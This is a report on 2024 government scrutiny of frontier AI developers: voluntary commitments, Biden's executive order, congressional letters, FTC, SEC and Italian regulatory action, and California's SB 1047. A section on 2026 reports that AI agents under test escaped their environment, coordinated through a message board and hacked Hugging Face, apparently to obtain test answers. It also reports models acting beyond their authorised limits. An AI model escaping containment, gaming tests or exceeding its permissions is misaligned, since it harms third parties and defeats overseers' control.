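# Regulatory scrutiny of frontier AI developers in 2024: internal safety reorganisation and external oversight

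## The developers, the promises and the rules at the start of 2024

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models whose general capabilities are at or near the highest available. During 2024, legislators and regulators pressed these companies to show that they were keeping their safety promises. That year, the companies also reorganised the teams and committees that assessed their models' risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the most extensive changes, dissolving some safety teams, moving others and setting up a safety committee of its board.

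President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of the dangers at issue. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or evade human control through deception. A company can test for these abilities before it releases a model. It matters who does the testing, because tests take time, a bad result may delay a product, and the testers usually work for the people who want to sell it.

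### Four terms and a question

An *internal safety structure* consists of the teams, officers, committees and written procedures that a company uses to judge and limit the risks of its own models. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. *External review* is the examination of a developer's models or conduct by people whom the developer does not employ or direct. An *audit* is an external review that checks conduct against a stated standard and reports whether the company met it, as a health inspector does when checking a restaurant against a hygiene code.

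The question is whether a company's internal safety structures and voluntary commitments can replace external review and audit. This report uses "the substitution claim" for the view that they can, and that compulsory external review is therefore unnecessary.

Large companies are already subject to outside checks in other parts of their business. Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook, described several in its proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual vote. A committee of Meta's board selects an outside accounting firm, Ernst & Young, to audit the accounts. Another committee oversees the choice of an independent assessor, who examines the company's privacy practices every two years; Meta runs its privacy programme under a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But when a shareholder proposal asked for a report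 on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, the board recommended a vote against it. The board considered the report "unnecessary" because Meta already had principles for responsible AI and the board already oversaw the risks. The proposal asked only for a report by Meta itself, which is much less than external review, but the board's reasoning resembles the substitution claim.

### The companies and who governed them

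No official list of frontier developers existed in January 2024, though the informal ones overlapped heavily. In September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) placed four American companies at the forefront: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That July, the same four had founded an industry body for safety research and shared practices, announced jointly in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Meta and Amazon were close behind and later joined it. The Forum defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market, and the promises to the White House contain a similar oddity.

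OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. OpenAI wrote at the time that the new company would put its mission, safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), ahead of returns to investors. By AGI it means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that investors, including Microsoft, accepted a cap on their profits of up to one hundred times their investment, and that OpenAI promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not the investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. Since a nonprofit has no shareholders, its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and typically only other directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce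 them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the renamed nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets directors of such a corporation weigh a stated public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this corporate form does not make directors accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The company therefore created a trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of stock with the power to elect a growing share of the board.

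In January 2024 Anthropic's trust did not yet choose a majority of the company's directors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, it would elect three of the five after May 2027, or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Two features weaken the trust as a check on the company. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent, and only the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that they would presumably not sue over a strategy that was unsafe and profitable.

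Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups were part of ordinary listed companies. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, which it already owned, with its own Brain research team. Demis Hassabis, who led the unit, told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that the work ahead called for greater speed and simpler decision-making. A new scientific board was to oversee the unit's research, but final authority lay with the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet listed ten directors in January 2024, including Google's two founders and its chief executive but not Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg was Meta's founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. The other nine nominees to Meta's board in 2024 counted as independent, but Zuckerberg controlled the vote on their seats. The board had standing committees for audit and risk, for pay and governance,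 and for privacy, but none for AI.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because, OpenAI (2023) said, he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Employees threatened to quit en masse and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The following Wednesday the company said that Altman would return, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), and Fortune (2023) reported his formal reinstatement a week later. Of the six people on the board before the dismissal, including Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, was on the new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting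 observer's place. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor also promised an independent review of what had happened, for which the board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December.

The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted five days. *Amoral Drift* attributes this to a gap in the company's governance. The title is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by shielding their directors from shareholders. But they still depended on staff with scarce skills and on large technology companies for money and computing power, and had given both groups a share in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that they push a company towards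 profit just as shareholders would. This fits the events of November well but tells us less about safety, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour and did not mention a dangerous model or a skipped test.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made a set of promises to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed up in September, namely Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. That made fifteen by January 2024 (Apple became the sixteenth in July). The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

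1. Have insiders and outsiders "red-team" models, which means attacking them on purpose to find flaws. The tests should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, a model's capacity to copy itself, and harms to society such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model, against hackers and insiders.
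4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from an AI system.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, their limits and the safety tests done.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, and empower trust and safety teams.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

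Some of these promises are concrete enough to check, such as publishing a report on a new model. It is harder to tell whether a company has broken others, because it is unclear what would count as failing to "work toward" sharing information, or how much power a safety team needs before a company has empowered it. The text does not specify who inside a company decides whether a model is safe to release, and it does not prevent a company from closing a safety team.

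The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, which excluded existing models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, both named in the text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September round changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That made more sense for the newcomers, several of which were unlikely ever to build a model stronger than GPT-4.

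The outside testing in the first commitment fell somewhat short of external review because each company was to design its own testing regime, "drawing on independent domain experts", and could therefore choose the experts and decide what they examined. Wang and colleagues identify the main design flaw as the White House's failure to create any mechanism for monitoring the commitments or reporting progress to the public, and the companies' later record was uneven.

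The signatories intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House, which had obtained the commitments, called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September 2023 described them as a bridge to government action.

### The executive order and the safety institutes

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it told federal agencies what to study and write, but section 4.2 put a duty on companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, which ran out on 28 January 2024, to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The company had to tell the government about three things:

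- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had fast connections between its machines and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to train a model using 10^26 operations.

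An executive order cannot create a power that no statute gives the president, so Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, not the public, and gave officials no power to approve a model or stop its release. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until NIST did so, a company had to hand over the results of whatever relevant tests it had chosen to run, which meant that a company that had run few tests had little to report.

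The order was also fragile, because a president can revoke an earlier president's order without asking Congress. Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025. Wang and colleagues observe that the revocation did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments. Those commitments therefore outlasted the one binding federal duty that covered some of the same ground.

The American and British governments also wanted to examine models themselves. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and built it out of a government taskforce on frontier AI set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it within NIST. (In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The institutes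 could offer developers testers who worked for neither the company nor its contractors, which the White House commitments did not provide. But NIST is not a regulator, and no statute gave the British institute a right of access, so at the start of 2024 a government tester could examine an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

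## What government scrutiny could compel in 2024

Scrutiny here means any demand by a public body that a developer explain, disclose or change its conduct. A developer can ignore some of these demands without legal consequences, but ignoring others leads to penalties or a court case. The examples below are ordered from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Form of scrutiny | Example | What refusal could cost | Subject |
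|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of request | Five senators to OpenAI, July | Nothing in law | Safety, security, employment terms |
| Public hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September | Contempt of Congress, but only after a subpoena | Safety and regulation |
| Compulsory information order | Federal Trade Commission to five companies, January | Daily penalties and a court order | Competition |
| Investigation | Securities and Exchange Commission into OpenAI, reported in February | Court enforcement of subpoenas | Investors |
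| Fine | Italian data protection authority against OpenAI, December | Forced collection, unless a court sets the fine aside | Privacy |

The ranking is rough, because congressional committees can back hearings with subpoenas and investigators can issue compulsory orders. The last column matters more, because it shows that the bodies that could compel answers were asking about competition, investors and personal data, while the legislators who wanted to know about safety relied on letters and willing witnesses. The main exception was the reporting duty in Biden's executive order.

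### The senators' letter to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024, four Democratic senators (Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner) and Angus King, an independent who caucused with them, wrote to Sam Altman, prompted by two months of bad press. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) lists the stories behind the letter: safety researchers had left, a hacker had breached the company, and OpenAI had reportedly rushed its new model, GPT-4o, through safety testing in a week.

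The letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024) contains twelve numbered questions and a deadline of 13 August. Senators acting on their own cannot compel an answer, because only the Senate or one of its committees can issue a subpoena. OpenAI still had reasons to reply. Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee and, as the senators noted, the company was working with national security agencies on cybersecurity tools. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early.

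Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* gives the main points of OpenAI's reply. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #76* (thezvi, 2024) goes through the reply question by question. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of OpenAI and judges at least one of its answers too harshly.

The senators began with computing power, without which a team can do little safety research on large models. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20 percent of its computing power. But half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the promise and what steps it was taking. Kwon replied that the company was upholding the commitment, which he said had always covered safety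 work across the company and not just one team, but he did not describe any steps.

The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also wrote that the computing power was for aligning superintelligence. "AI safety", the term in Kwon's reply, is much broader and could include routine work to improve ChatGPT's behaviour. For this reason thezvi calls the reply a lie, and it was at least a looser promise than the original.

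Kwon did little to clear up a second confusion. The senators wrote of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, but the company had promised 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If its total over those years came to ten times what it had secured by that date, 2 percent of the total would be enough to keep the promise.

Four of the questions dealt with employees. Departing staff had signed agreements never to criticise OpenAI, and could lose equity they had already earned if they broke them. The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce these agreements. Kwon confirmed this, except for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. His answer was clear, but OpenAI had already announced the change in May.

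The senators had also thought of a way around such a pledge. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so employees mostly turn them into cash through tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges. A company could leave a critic's shares untouched but exclude the critic from these sales. The senators asked whether OpenAI would remove any terms that allowed this. Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but he did not mention tender offers. It is odd that he left this open, since the company would have given up very little by saying yes.

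The reply was more specific about channels for raising concerns. According to the passages quoted in Warren and Trahan (2024), OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, and its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and told staff that they could report to any government agency. thezvi scores the senators' question about retaliation as unanswered, which seems wrong given these passages. But Kwon did not say whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, although the senators had asked directly. Warren, a senator, and Trahan, a member of the House, sent Altman their own questions on 8 August, a week after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to him.

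They also asked how OpenAI protected its models from thieves and foreign governments. Kwon described restricted access and technical controls in general terms, and pointed to the arrival of Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Vagueness is easier to defend here than elsewhere in the reply, because the letter was public and details could have helped someone trying to steal the models.

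The senators asked OpenAI whether it let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it planned to involve them in its testing and governance, for instance in its new Safety and Security Committee. By thezvi's count, OpenAI said yes to both. But the questions were easy to say yes to. A company can truthfully say it allows independent testing even if it gives a few chosen experts a few days with an early version of a model and forbids them to publish. The senators did not ask how long the testers had, which version they saw or what they could say afterwards.

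The senators' ninth question was harder to answer in general terms. They asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving US government agencies its next foundation model for testing before release. Kwon's letter contained no such commitment. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide "early access to our next foundation model". The institute announced a signed agreement at the end of August.

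The last three questions were about evidence. The senators asked what misuse OpenAI had seen after releasing its recent models, and how large a problem had to be before its monitoring would catch it. OpenAI mentioned some malicious accounts it had shut down but gave no threshold. It did not say whether it would publish assessments of the effects of models already on the market. The senators also wanted documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet the White House commitments. OpenAI restated the commitments and described its existing procedures.

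Some of what Kwon offered was real, as OpenAI had held back a voice-cloning tool and its video generator, Sora, partly out of concern about misuse. Even Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this. But most of the questions OpenAI left open required a number, a document or a specific commitment, which a senator would have needed to check the rest. Mowshowitz accepts that a senator's letter has no force of law and that OpenAI was entitled to refuse. His complaint is about "not answering and not admitting you're not answering".

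### A hearing without the company

A congressional hearing can have more force than a letter, because a committee can subpoena a witness and refer one who defies it for prosecution. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law did not need that power on 17 September 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, and none of them ran an AI company:

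- Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman;
- Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google;
- William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff;
- David Evan Harris, a policy adviser who had earlier worked at Meta.

The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it. Its purpose was to hear from people with inside knowledge of the industry and to discuss rules that might protect the public.

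Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, described his three years at OpenAI, which was raising billions of dollars to build AGI. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he told the senators (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management*, 2024). He said that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Kwon's letter contained nothing as concrete about security. However, Saunders was describing the past, and no one from OpenAI was there to say whether the company had fixed the problem.

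Legislators can also try to hold a company to statements made at a hearing. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023 that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including "internal and external testing prior to release". Warren and Trahan quoted those words to him fifteen months later, when they asked whether any OpenAI product had skipped its safety review. But the September hearing did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, and Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in 2024.

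### Legal force, on other subjects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had much more power to compel information. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Alphabet's with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers about a company's business for a general study, without accusing the company of anything.

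The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each recipient 45 days to submit a report sworn to by a company official. Each company had to hand over the partnership agreements, senior managers' analyses of the deal, and documents showing how far one partner influenced the other's product launches, pricing and hiring. If it could not answer a question fully, it had to "explain in what respects and why the answer is incomplete". Kwon's reply to the senators would not have met that standard, because it skipped several questions without explanation.

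A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel such an order (FTC, 2025), and the commission can go to court if the company does not comply. The statute, as published on the federal document site govinfo, also sets a penalty for failing to file of $100 for each day of default, starting 30 days after a notice. Inflation adjustments have raised the sum, but it is still trivial for a company the size of Microsoft. The bigger threats are a court order and the risk of prison for anyone who wilfully puts a false statement in a report.

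The five companies supplied information until September 2024, and the commission's staff published their findings in January 2025 as the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public accounts collected by the staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The orders revealed more about the terms. The investors had significant equity, some rights to revenue, and varying degrees of consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and the investors could see sensitive information about the developers' models and finances.

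The terms of the deals bear indirectly on safety because they show some of the ways the investors that *Amoral Drift* counts among the "superstakeholders" could influence a developer. But the commission was studying competition, and it did not ask how the companies tested for dangerous capabilities or who could stop a release. Its staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they combined or anonymised some of the information to protect trade secrets. The public learned about the deals a year after the orders went out, with some details missing. The senators had received a public answer in nine days, but it left out much more.

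The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors, was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The SEC was reportedly examining Altman's internal communications and had sent the company a subpoena in December 2023, the month after the board dismissed him. OpenAI was not a listed company, but US securities law also forbids deceiving investors in private companies.

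Unlike an FTC study, an investigation of this kind can end in a lawsuit and penalties. The SEC brought no public case against OpenAI in 2024. The agency's role also limited its interest in safety. A skipped safety test would matter to it mainly if OpenAI had told investors something false or misleading about the test. In July, OpenAI staff gave the SEC a separate complaint saying the company's secrecy agreements broke federal rules protecting whistleblowers.

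Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the only one of these bodies to punish OpenAI in 2024. In December it announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about this, had failed to notify the regulator of a data breach in March 2023, and had no proper check on users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. European Union law would have allowed a larger fine, of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

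The Garante had got quicker results in spring 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month and brought it back with new privacy notices and an age check. No American agency had comparable power over an unsafe model in 2024.

### Congress writes again in 2026

Two years later, members of Congress were still asking about safety by letter. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. On 10 August, Casar (2026), a House Democrat from Texas, and 28 colleagues wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and to answer 23 questions by 24 August.

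These questions were harder to answer in general terms than those of 2024. The five senators had often asked whether OpenAI had a procedure or planned to do something. Casar and colleagues asked when the models had first reached the internet, and how many times models had done so without permission. They also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. They wanted to know the level, the date, who had decided, and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test.

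OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred Casar to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was "insufficient" and that the company had not released the logs. He objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, though agents had begun using message boards in May.

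By then, much about the attack was public. Casar cited reports that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a makeshift message board and about 700 had joined in. The agents had first got past OpenAI's internet barrier on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests had continued each time. This is far more than the senators learned in 2024, but it is hard to credit the letter with much of it, because a serious break-in at another company would have brought pressure for an explanation anyway.

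Casar listed nine matters he considered unanswered, including the number of unauthorised internet connections, the classification of the models, earlier tests in which monitoring had reportedly been disconnected, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. As in 2024, several of the missing items were counts, dates and documents. The list is Casar's account of an exchange he took part in, but most of the items are specific enough for a reader to check against OpenAI's reply.

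The demand for public logs was the most open to objection because logs of a successful attack can contain stolen passwords or methods that other attackers could copy. The FTC's 2024 order had addressed a similar problem by letting companies mark their answers confidential. Members of Congress writing as individuals cannot offer the same legal protection, so a company answering them has a reason to withhold information even when it has no wrongdoing to conceal.

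Anthropic, which had also disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations during tests, received a similar letter and a similar assessment of its reply. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the company did not fully answer most of the questions and did not say how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to provide fuller answers.

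He could not enforce that date because the signatories were all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House and its committees' subpoenas. On the day of the first letters, members also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

The state attorneys general (2026) who had written to OpenAI about the same break-in on 4 August were in a stronger position, because they could sue. They told the company to preserve its records, including its policies for safe testing and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. They warned that if it did not and a lawsuit followed, a court could punish it for destroying evidence.

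## SB 1047 and the binding laws that followed

When five senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, they could cite no statute on how a company should test a dangerous model. California's legislature was close to passing one, Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener. It approved the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that impose some of the same duties, though the American ones are weaker in most respects.

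A law of this kind has four parts: whom it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for a breach. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, a strict duty to test models achieves little if nobody outside the company reviews the tests, or if the company can ignore an auditor's findings without penalty.

### What SB 1047 would have required

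The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the computing power also cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, describes the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

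Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model, when it would shut the model down and how it could amend the protocol. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Several of the White House commitments would have been too vague to meet that requirement. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol as written and publish the text, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

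Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer could not release the model or use it commercially if it posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm.

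"Unreasonable" is a vague word, but courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases. Under the bill, they could consider how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. Precautions well below those of its rivals could therefore have counted against a developer.

The bar on release did not apply while a company was only training or evaluating a model, though the duties to secure the model and take reasonable care applied from the start of training. The gap in the release bar seemed minor in 2024 but looks larger now, because the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

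SB 1047 would have relied mainly on auditors to check compliance. From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. The auditor would have reported breaches and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had the power to do their jobs. The public would have seen a redacted report, while the Attorney General could have demanded the full one. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

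Under SB 1047, a company would have chosen its own auditor, which would have given the auditor a reason to please the client. Financial auditing has the same problem. To counter this, the bill would have let the state write rules for the audits and would have fined auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report.

Developers faced larger fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only skipped its audit risked a lawsuit and a court order, but not a fine this large.

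### The August amendments and the companies' letters

The June version had given the state a larger role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a new Frontier Model Division that would accredit auditors, review companies' yearly certifications and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Developers would also have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

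In mid-August Wiener accepted amendments that dropped the proposed division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The amendments also removed criminal liability for perjury in the compliance filings, limited fines largely to cases of harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which protected start-ups that adapt freely available models.

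SB 1047's audit requirement changed in two ways between June and the final text. Its start date moved up from 2028 to 2026, which made the bill stricter. But the June version would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model or using it outside testing. In the final version, the auditor would only have written an annual report and could not have held up a release.

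Anthropic had asked for many of these amendments in July. It wanted the law to focus on penalties after a disaster and leave companies free to decide how to prevent one. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Amodei expected the bill to make companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, and to clarify what care the law required. The company still worried that the state could use audits and official guidance to intervene before any harm occurred, a power the amended bill had kept.

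On the same day, Jason Kwon, the OpenAI strategy chief who had answered the senators three weeks earlier, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI because the risks concerned national security and because differing state laws would hinder companies. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. The bill would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so leaving the state would not have exempted them. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but did not expect it to.

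Wiener had the stronger argument, at least about the threat to leave. The argument for federal law was more serious, because national security agencies have information about weapons that a state agency lacks. But it only supported choosing a federal law over a state one, and Congress was unlikely to pass one soon in August 2024.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, replied to the company in an open letter on 22 August. They wrote that they no longer trusted it to develop its systems safely and honestly, and pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Their letter is better evidence of what two informed former employees thought of OpenAI than of the bill's merits, because someone can distrust the company and still think SB 1047 badly drafted.

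### Newsom's veto, premise by premise

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to how the bill tried to prevent one.

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. The objection has some merit. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong V3 model and put the computing cost of the final training run at under $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. From 2027 the state agency could have lowered the bill's threshold for computing operations, but not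 the one for cost. However, if small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to cover them as well, and it does not explain why large ones should go uncovered in the meantime.

The next premise was that regulation should depend on how people use a system. SB 1047 applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether a company deployed it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Regulating by use suits harms such as biased hiring, where the danger comes from the use, but it suits the bill's critical harms much less well. A general-purpose chatbot that can help someone design a pathogen has that ability whether the company sells it for drafting emails or for laboratory work. Newsom was right that the paperwork would have applied to every covered model, but the bill would have barred release only if there was an unreasonable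 risk of critical harm.

Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence, and objected that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities had informed the bill. But companies hold much of that evidence, and SB 1047 would have produced more of it by requiring developers to record their tests, report incidents and admit auditors. Newsom also accepted in his message that a legislature that refuses to wait for a catastrophe must act while some of the evidence is missing.

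The bill was more flexible than Governor Newsom suggested in his veto message, where he also objected that the law had to keep pace with the technology. Companies had to review their protocols every year, the state could update the training threshold, and "reasonable care" becomes more demanding as the industry learns what works.

The remaining objection was that the bill would hurt innovation. Its supporters could point to the $100 million threshold, which excluded nearly every start-up. The committee had also noted in June that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. The assessments would have added little burden for a company that did follow them, though audits and lawsuits would still have cost it money.

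The objection was stronger for companies that publish their model weights, as Meta does. Anyone can modify such a model, and its original developer cannot take it back. SB 1047 did not require developers to shut down copies outside their control, but it did require them to take reasonable care over many modified copies. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised against publishing the weights. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous the model is, which nobody could determine for models that did not yet exist.

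Wiener responded that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He overlooked the reporting duty in Biden's order, but Trump revoked the order less than four months later.

### SB 53 and the audit that disappeared

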